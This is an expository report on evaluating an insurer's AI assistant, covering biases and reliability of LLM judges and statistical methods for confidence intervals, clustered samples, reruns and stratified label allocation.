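A model may be able to grade a task it can't reliably solve. Apostolakis and colleagues asked 13 models to solve problems about the forces in trusses and to find a mistake inserted into a worked solution. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems, but each found at least 90% of the mistakes because it had visible working to check. These mistakes were clean and artificial, however, and a misread exclusion would probably be harder to spot. The insurer could still make its judge's task easier by having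 the assistant show how it calculated each payment.

In the same study, simulated students who had solved a problem correctly insisted that their work was wrong. The models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of these correct solutions, even though the models had solved the same problems. The study didn't include a neutral question about correct work, so the pressure may not have caused some of these rejections. The insurer should still avoid telling its judge to "find the mistake" in every answer.

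Judges can misgrade answers even when they have a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference tend to mark down correct answers that the reference leaves out. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct references with false ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training. The judges often graded by their training instead of the reference, and common changes to the instructions did not solve the problem. An insurer whose policies cover blocked drains, which most policies exclude, could have this problem even with a correct reference. It should test its judge on such unusual clauses in particular.

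### Position, length, formatting and family

In much of the research on judge bias, a model chooses the better of two answers. In earlier studies, 25% to 50% of verdicts changed when researchers swapped the order of the answers. Recent models generally do better, but they vary widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

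A small average bias can hide many unstable verdicts, because changes in favor of the first answer and changes in favor of the second can cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points in that test, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found, on other questions, that it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were shown in a different order. This is less of a problem for the insurer, because order matters much less when a judge grades one answer at a time.

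The evidence is mixed on whether judge models favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding content, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter answer slightly more often. Norman and colleagues also tested all three models. The padding test isolates length better, because ordinary pairs of answers also differ in content, but it used only 50 pairs.

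Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, lists and bold type to one with the same content but without them. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. All five judges are now old models, and a preference for formatting when comparing two answers may not affect a verdict of right or wrong. The insurer can check whether it does by having its own judge grade the same answers with and without formatting.

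Judges also tend to favor their own answers, even when they grade one answer at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

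Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that stronger ones were often no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical test from November, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written it made little difference. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in Yang and colleagues' tests. A simpler precaution is for the insurer to choose a judge from a different model family than its assistant.

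### Mistakes that models share

A judge from another model family can still make the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

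Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the key was wrong. The models in this study are now old, but better models may make the problem worse if their errors keep growing more alike.

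Adding judge models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows how this can mislead a buyer. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system seemed significantly better when the researchers counted each judge's vote as separate evidence, but not when they allowed for shared errors.

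How a panel combines its votes can also matter. Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to check comments on student programs. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

### Why high agreement can hide missed errors

A judge that passes every answer would agree with perfect reviewers on 91.7% of the insurer's queries, because 91.7% of the answers are right. It would find no errors at all. The table compares it with two other imaginary judges that have almost the same agreement:

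| | Passes everything | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers it passes | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong answers it flags | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Agreement with perfect reviewers | 91.7% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Error rate it reports | 0% | 3.9% | 14.8% |

The first row is judge sensitivity, the share of truly correct answers that the judge passes. The second is judge specificity, the share of truly wrong answers that it flags. Judge quality, or J, is their sum minus 1. It is 0 for the first judge, 0.23 for the lenient one and 0.82 for the strict one. The strict judge is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although its reported error rate is far too high.

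Judge models can be too lenient. Most of those that Jain and colleagues tested passed more than 96% of valid comments but flagged less than 25% of invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with people about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also passed the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better on the same task.

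Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, a judge and human raters agreed on 88% of answers to legal questions. The judge marked 37.9% of the answers wrong and the raters marked 28.0%, mainly because the judge rejected answers that were accurate but not specific enough. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite. The insurer can't know in advance whether its judge will be lenient or strict, so it has to measure both kinds of mistake.

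Kappa is a better guide than raw agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of roughly 0.48. Kappa alone is not enough, because a good result on one test may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but next to last on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognize objectively correct answers.

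A single kappa can also hide poor agreement in one area. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which the kappa between experts and a judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the answers. The insurer should therefore check its judge separately on disputed exclusions, which produce more than half of the errors.

Measuring specificity takes a fair number of wrong answers, which are rare. The hamel.dev guide recommends a final check of the judge on 30 to 50 passing and 30 to 50 failing examples for each type of failure. Even if the insurer treated all its errors as one type, it would have to grade about 360 to 600 random answers to find 30 to 50 failures. With enough human labels, it can use a formula to correct the judge's count, but Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that such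 corrections become unstable when J is small.

### Where judge models are useful

The main argument for judge models is that they cost less than people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. In Soumik's tests, each verdict cost from about 0.1 to 1.5 cents. At those prices, grading the answers to all of the insurer's 120,000 yearly queries would cost $120 to $1,800, although long policy documents would raise the price. An expert who needed five minutes per answer would take 10,000 hours to grade them all.

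A judge model that can read every answer will also cover parts of the workload that barely appear in a sample of 400. If one type of policy accounts for only 0.5% of queries, the sample will contain about two of them, while a full year contains 600. Even an imperfect judge could point reviewers to a cluster of suspicious answers among those 600.

Judge models are usually consistent. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 300 answers again, it gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them with a reference answer and 97.3% without one. This consistency makes it easier to compare two versions of an assistant, but a consistent judge can also repeat the same mistake. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, but also the largest position bias.

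On some tasks, judge models grade about as well as people. In *Why Don't You Know?*, a judge with clear labels and reference answers matched a human annotator on 98% to 100% of factual questions. Newer models are also better at recognizing correct answers without human help. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Claim calculations are the most promising place for the insurer to start using a judge model, because experts can prepare reference answers and the judge only has to compare amounts. Many routine questions also have a clear answer in the policy. Answers about disputed exclusions are the hardest to leave to a judge model, because experts may disagree about them and the model may apply the usual meaning of a clause instead of the insurer's.

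## Calculating the error rate from a small sample

Suppose the insurer draws 200 queries at random, and its experts, grading without mistakes, find 16 wrong answers. The estimated error rate is 16/200, or 8%. Another 200 queries would have given a somewhat different figure, so the insurer also needs a range. The size of the workload hardly affects that range, which would be about the same for 12 million queries as for the insurer's 120,000.

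### The textbook interval and the Wilson interval

If p is the true error rate, the number of wrong answers in a random sample of n follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The insurer doesn't know p. The textbook method, also called the Wald or normal-approximation interval, uses the observed rate p̂ instead. It also assumes that estimates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center:

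p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 16 errors in 200, the standard error is 1.92 percentage points and the interval is 4.2% to 11.8%.

This method works badly when errors are few. A sample that by chance has too few errors gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low. With 1 error in 50 answers, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. With no errors, it shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though 50 correct answers don't prove that the assistant never makes errors.

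The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true rate would produce. It contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the insurer, this gives 5.0% to 12.6%. If the true rate were 12.6%, the standard error would be 2.35 points, and the observed 8% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The textbook interval has an upper limit of 11.8% because it uses the smaller standard error of 1.92 points throughout.

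The Wilson interval is centered at 8.8%, slightly above the observed rate, as if the insurer had added about four imaginary answers, half of them wrong. The Agresti–Coull method is a shortcut based on this. It adds two wrong answers and two right ones, then applies the textbook formula to the resulting 18 errors in 204 answers, which gives an interval of 4.9% to 12.7%.

Given the insurer's true error rate of 8.3%, the binomial distribution implies that, in samples of 200, the textbook interval contains the true rate 93.3% of the time and the Wilson interval 96.1%. The textbook interval lies entirely below the true rate in 5.2% of samples and entirely above it in 1.5%, so it is more than three times as likely to understate the assistant's error rate as to overstate it.

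### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. If a sample of 200 contains 16 errors, the lower end of the interval is the error rate at which 16 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 16 or fewer would. For random samples, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary. It suits an insurer that has promised a regulator at least 95% confidence.

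A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate seemed before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After the test, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + wrong answers, 1 + right answers)

For the insurer this is Beta(17, 185), and the middle 95% of it runs from 5.0% to 12.6%.

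| Errors found | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in 200 | 4.2% to 11.8% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 4.6% to 12.7% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| 1 in 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 10.4% |
| 0 in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.0% to 7.0% |

Hughes (2026), in *Your AI Eval Isn't a Test. It's a Measurement*, prefers Bayesian intervals because they mean what managers usually think confidence intervals mean. Given the data and the prior, a 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. A 95% confidence interval, by contrast, comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The posterior distribution used to calculate the Bayesian interval also gives the probability that the error rate is below a chosen threshold. With the uniform prior, for example, there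 is about an 80% probability that the insurer's error rate is below 10%.

The prior matters most when errors are few. Hughes uses Beta(2, 2), which is equivalent to starting with two right answers and two wrong ones. With 16 errors in 200, using this prior instead of the uniform one moves each end of the interval by at most half a percentage point. With no errors in 50, the insurer can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5.7% under the uniform prior, but only that it is below 8.6% under Beta(2, 2). An insurer that uses a Bayesian interval should therefore choose its prior before the test and report it.

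### The case against the textbook interval

The textbook formula is still common in AI evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for independent questions, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many specialized evaluations are too small for this approximation.

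One study tested the textbook, Wilson and Bayesian 95% intervals on simulated evaluations. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended 95% at every size.

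Statisticians had long known about the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the textbook interval's success rate is erratic and that common rules for when it is safe "cannot be trusted". For small samples, they recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior.

Later work on AI evaluation mostly supports Bowyer and colleagues on estimating a single error rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that the textbook interval could contain the true value less than 60% of the time when samples were under 50 and accuracy was high. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simple. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results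 on 15 to 100 cases. It disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues mainly about comparing two systems on the same questions, where an older formula did better than their Bayesian method.

Arawjo also advises against the bootstrap for samples under 100. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the graded answers, with replacement, and measures how much the error rate varies among them. If the original sample contains no errors, none of the new samples will either, so the bootstrap, like the textbook interval, gives a range from zero to zero.

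The main argument for the textbook formula is that it works well enough in large samples, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it does. With 160 errors in a sample of 2,000, its interval differs from the Wilson interval by less than 0.1 percentage points at either end. But the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate with software and also works in small samples, so the insurer has little reason to use anything else by default.

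### When the sample contains no errors

An assistant with a true error rate p gives n right answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of 50 answers contains no errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. This is lower than the 7.1% in the table because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong at the upper end, while a two-sided interval splits it into 2.5% at each end. For n answers with no errors, the rule of three approximates the one-sided bound as 3/n, which is 6% here.

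Solving the formula for n gives the number of answers that must be checked, with no errors found, to show that the error rate is below a chosen limit. That number is 59 for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Demonstrating a very low error rate therefore requires a large sample, even if the system makes no mistakes during the test.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of 59 answers without an error is only 30%. The insurer could instead plan a larger sample that allows some errors. To show that the rate is below 5%, it needs 93 answers if it allows one error and 124 if it allows two. It has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed before the test starts. If it plans for 59, finds an error and then extends the test to 93, it gives the assistant a second chance to pass, which the 95% confidence level doesn't account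 for.

### How many queries to grade

The width of the interval shrinks slowly as the sample grows. These are the Wilson intervals when 8% of the graded answers are wrong:

| Queries graded | Errors found | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.2% to 18.8% | 15.7 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 10.9 |
| 200 | 16 | 5.0% to 12.6% | 7.6 |
| 400 | 32 | 5.7% to 11.1% | 5.4 |
| 800 | 64 | 6.3% to 10.1% | 3.8 |
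| 1,600 | 128 | 6.8% to 9.4% | 2.7 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many queries. A sample of 100 queries is enough to make the vendor's 3% look implausible for the insurer's workload, but 1,600 would not be enough to tell whether the true rate is 7% or 9%.

The required sample size also depends on the error rate. According to Anglin, a margin of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points requires 562 cases when the error rate is 10% and 314 when it is 5%. Anglin notes that only cases in the group of interest count towards these totals. A random sample of 200 queries contains about 30 disputed exclusions. If the system gets 9 of them wrong, the Wilson interval for the error rate on disputed exclusions is 17% to 48%. The width of that interval is one reason to deliberately add more disputed exclusions to the sample.

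### Queries from the same conversation

All these calculations assume that the insurer drew each query separately. If it instead drew 50 conversations at random and graded the answers to all four queries in each, it would still have 200 graded answers. But errors in a conversation tend to occur together, so the fourth answer adds less information than the first.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the answers in each conversation are all right or all wrong. With an error rate of 8% and a ρ of 0.3, the chance that an answer is wrong rises from 8% to about 36% if another answer in the same conversation is wrong. For conversations of m queries, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

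design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect here is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 200/1.9, or 105, independent ones. Using 105 as the sample size in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 5.0%–12.6% to 4.2%–14.8%.

Miller's method doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ. It calculates a clustered standard error directly from the graded answers:

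clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂)

Here yᵢ is 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum covers every pair of different answers from the same conversation, counted in both orders. Two wrong answers add a large amount to the sum, while a wrong answer paired with a right one subtracts a little, so the standard error grows if errors cluster in the same conversations.

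The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was only about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them contained the true value too rarely in small samples, and only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters contained it often enough at every sample size. They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian alternative, but Anglin has since tested one, which reduces the effective sample size slightly further to allow for the small number of clusters. In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, this raised the share of Agresti–Coull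 intervals that contained the true value from 93.0% to 94.7%. For the insurer's 50 conversations, it would reduce the effective sample size from 105 to about 100.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real evaluation results. One experiment used math problems generated from templates, with different names and numbers in each version. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score about half the time. Computing the intervals by resampling whole templates raised that rate only to 85%, because 10 templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

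Qiu got better results using a value of ρ estimated beforehand from other problems. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their success rate to between 93% and 98%. The insurer could estimate ρ from the conversations in its development set. It should not use a value from another kind of task, because the typical ρ was 0.74 for the math templates but about 0.04 for software tasks from the same project.

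The insurer can avoid most of this by drawing individual queries from its full list, since 200 random draws from 120,000 queries will rarely include two from the same conversation. Errors may also cluster among queries about the same clause, but that doesn't distort the interval if the insurer drew each query separately.

### New queries or repeated runs

The assistant may also answer the same query correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Hughes notes that this can happen even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The insurer's estimate therefore depends on the run as well as on which queries it drew. If each of n queries gets K runs, and the insurer averages the results for each query,

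variance of the estimate = (variance between queries + variance between runs / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second part. New queries reduce both.

Suppose the assistant always gets 3.3% of queries wrong, gets another 10% wrong half the time, and is always right on the rest. Its error rate is 8.3%. The variance between queries is 0.051 and the variance between runs is 0.025, with these results:

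| Test | Answers graded | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 queries, one run each | 200 | 1.95 |
| 200 queries, two runs each | 400 | 1.78 |
| 200 queries, unlimited runs | unlimited | 1.60 |
| 400 queries, one run each | 400 | 1.38 |

For the same number of graded answers, new queries are never worse than reruns and usually much better. Reruns help more if the assistant is inconsistent on many queries. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

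Reruns can be worthwhile if a new query costs much more than another answer to an old one. A standard result for two-stage sampling gives the most efficient number of runs:

K = √((variance between runs / variance between queries) × (cost of a new query / cost of a run))

If an expert needs 20 minutes to work out the right payment for a claim and one minute to grade each answer against it, K is about 3. If working out the payment takes only as long as grading one answer, K is below 1, so the insurer should run each query once.

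The insurer also needs to run each query more than once to learn whether the system's errors are repeatable. One run per query cannot separate variation between runs from variation between queries, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, used three. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for agents that operate software. Variation between runs shows how reliably an agent solves a given problem, and variation between problems shows how well it copes with different ones. The paper also warns against counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If an agent pays a claim incorrectly, a correct second attempt does little to help because the agent has already sent the money.

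With three runs on each of 200 queries, the insurer should average the runs for each query and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages, because repeated runs of the same query are not independent. Treating them as independent can make the interval far too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that accounted for repeated trials under the same conditions were typically 4.1 times as wide as those that treated every trial as independent.

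The insurer also shouldn't lower the temperature just to get steadier results, because it would then be measuring a system its customers never use. Miller gives an example with true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1. At its normal temperature, the model's average accuracy is 67%. At temperature zero, it always picks whichever answer it is more likely to give, and accuracy rises to 75%.

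### What mixed models add

In their NIST report, Keller and colleagues propose a more elaborate way of estimating generalized accuracy, the accuracy on all questions similar to those in a benchmark. They use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the abilities of systems and the difficulties of questions together. In a simple version,

log(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer) = system's ability − question's difficulty

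The logarithm keeps the predicted chance between 0% and 100%. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread from the data.

Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). For generalized accuracy, all methods gave similar estimates but different intervals. NIST reports that the ordinary formula gave valid but wide intervals, that averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and that the mixed model narrowed them further.

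The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The tested systems averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions but less when a system repeated the same question. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding new questions on the table task and from rerunning the same questions on the logic task.

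The difficulty estimates can also reveal faults in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, questions their writers had labeled as harder were not reliably harder for the language models. The insurer's experts might be similarly poor at guessing which queries the assistant will find hard.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, especially that the model describes the spread of difficulty well. If the insurer's queries fell into a large easy group and a small group that the assistant almost always got wrong, a single bell curve would fit badly. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. They also need to convert estimated ability back into an error rate, because ability scores don't always match accuracy. Jo and Wilson point out that, in some related models, two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability scores if they fail on different questions.

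Mixed models are most useful for data with several layers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a Bayesian mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, to separate the effects of the model, the harness, the task and their combinations. An insurer that tested several assistants on the same queries, with several runs each, could fit a similar model. If it runs one assistant once on each of 200 separately drawn queries, the data have no such layers, and the Wilson interval is enough.

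## Choosing which queries to label

The insurer can measure the error rate on disputed exclusions more precisely than a simple random sample would by choosing how many queries to label from each of its three strata, then drawing them at random within each one. It first has to sort all 120,000 queries into strata. A small classifier can do this, and its mistakes don't bias the estimate as long as the insurer uses the same sorting to draw the queries and to calculate each stratum's share.

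### Dividing 200 labels among three strata

The stratified estimate is the same weighted sum as the overall error rate, with each stratum's rate estimated from its labels:

estimated error rate = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

Here Wₕ is stratum h's share of the workload, and p̂ₕ is the share of wrong answers among its labeled queries. Suppose the insurer labels 60 routine questions, 81 claim calculations and 59 disputed exclusions, and finds 1, 6 and 18 wrong answers. The estimate is 0.50 × 1.7% + 0.35 × 7.4% + 0.15 × 30.5%, or 8.0%. Dividing the 25 errors by 200 would give 12.5%, because disputed exclusions make up about 30% of the sample but only 15% of the workload.

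When the sample is a tiny part of each stratum, the variance of the estimate is

variance = Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

where pₕ is the stratum's true error rate and nₕ the number of labels it gets. With the observed rates in place of the true ones, the standard error in this example is about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 11.1%. Like the textbook interval, this one is too narrow if a stratum has no errors in the sample.

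The insurer's true error rates give these standard errors for different ways of dividing the labels:

| Method | Routine questions | Claim calculations | Disputed exclusions | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 100 | about 70 | about 30 | 1.95 |
| Proportional allocation | 100 | 70 | 30 | 1.83 |
| Equal allocation | 67 | 67 | 66 | 1.67 |
| Neyman allocation | 60 | 81 | 59 | 1.65 |

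Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the workload. It is better than simple random sampling because it fixes the number of labels from each stratum, whereas a random sample could easily contain 23 or 37 disputed exclusions.

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, gives the smallest possible variance for a fixed number of labels:

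nₕ ∝ Wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its error rate is close to 50%, where individual results vary most. Under proportional allocation, one more label on a disputed exclusion would reduce the variance about ten times as much as one more on a routine question. Moving labels from routine questions to disputed exclusions helps until one more label would reduce the variance equally in every stratum, which happens when the three strata have about 60, 81 and 59 labels.

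If some labels cost more than others, the insurer should also divide each stratum's weight by the square root of its cost per label. If disputed exclusions take four times as long to grade as other queries, their stratum should get half as many labels, relative to the other strata, as it would without this adjustment.

Neyman allocation modestly improves the estimate of the overall error rate. Its variance is about 28% lower than with simple random sampling, so the insurer would need about 280 random labels to match its 200. The larger benefit is a more precise estimate for disputed exclusions. With 9 errors in 30 labels, the Wilson interval for that stratum is 17% to 48%, and with 18 errors in 59 it is 20% to 43%. The insurer could instead label 100 disputed exclusions and 50 queries of each other kind. With 30 errors in the 100, the interval would be 22% to 40%, and the standard error for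 the whole workload would be 1.80 points, still slightly lower than under proportional allocation.

### Pilots and the labels they waste

The Neyman formula requires the error rates that the insurer is trying to find, but a rough guess is often good enough. If the insurer used the vendor's rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, it would label 71, 84 and 45 queries. The standard error would be 1.68 points instead of 1.65, even though the vendor's rate for disputed exclusions is a third of the true rate.

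The insurer could also test in two stages, first labeling a small pilot sample in each stratum to estimate the error rates, then dividing the remaining labels by the Neyman formula. If the pilot has 10 queries per stratum, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will find no errors in the routine questions or the claim calculations but at least one in the disputed exclusions. The estimated variance in the first two strata would then be zero, so the formula would give all 170 remaining labels to disputed exclusions. The final estimate would be about 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%, with a reported standard error of only half a percentage point.

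One remedy is to add half a wrong answer and half a right one to each pilot before calculating its error rate, so that a pilot with no errors in 10 answers gives an estimate of 4.5% instead of zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction.

The insurer must also decide how to use the pilot labels in the final estimate. Pooling them with the later labels in each stratum can bias the estimate. If the pilot happens to find too few errors in a stratum, that stratum gets few further labels and its low estimate tends to persist, while a stratum where the pilot finds too many errors gets more labels, which tend to correct its high estimate.

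Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the pilot labels only for the pilot queries themselves and estimating the error rate on all other queries from the second stage. With 120,000 queries, however, this gives the pilot almost no weight. For the insurer, the standard error would be about 1.87 points on average, worse than proportional allocation without a pilot. If the insurer decided beforehand to give the pilot's estimate 15% of the weight and the second stage's estimate 85%, the result would be unbiased with a standard error of about 1.72 points. Equal allocation has a slightly lower standard error than that and needs no pilot.

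Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, found similar problems when deciding how many times to run each task in a benchmark. When a task's pilot runs all succeeded or all failed, the simple rule estimated its variance as zero and usually gave it only the required minimum of one additional run. Even with settings chosen in hindsight, the rule reduced the variance of the benchmark score by only 5.7% to 8.5% compared with running every task equally often. A Bayesian method that combined information from all the tasks reduced it by 12.8% to 33.6%.

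### How TS-Neyman chooses the next label

Instead of committing to one division after a pilot, an evaluator can choose each label in light of all the earlier ones. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. Label at least two queries in each stratum.
2. For each stratum, use the labels so far to calculate how plausible each possible variance is, and draw one value at random from that distribution.
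3. Calculate how much one more label in each stratum would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if the drawn values were true. For a stratum with share W, drawn variance v and n labels so far, the reduction is W²v / (n(n + 1)).
4. Label one more query from the stratum with the largest reduction, update its distribution, and return to step 2 until the labels run out.

The random draws keep a stratum from getting too few labels. When a stratum has only two labeled queries, both answered correctly, a wide range of variances is still plausible, so the method will sometimes draw a high one and label another query from that stratum. As labels accumulate, the range narrows and the division of labels among strata approaches the Neyman allocation.

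Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated workload with five strata, whose error rates ranged from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. With 100 to 2,000 labels, its mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal Neyman allocation's. Equal allocation was 36% to 49% worse than the ideal. A two-stage test with a small pilot had 4 to 38 times the ideal mean squared error.

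The paper did not compare TS-Neyman with proportional allocation, which needs neither a pilot nor any updating. By the variance formula, proportional allocation would be about 14% worse than the ideal on this workload, so TS-Neyman could improve on it only slightly.

The second test used real online comments and a classifier that labels them. Morikawa and colleagues divided the comments into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. The classifier misclassified 31.2% of the comments in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident. TS-Neyman stayed within about 8% of the ideal, and its squared error was roughly 7% to 14% lower than that of equal allocation, which was identical to proportional allocation because the groups were the same size.

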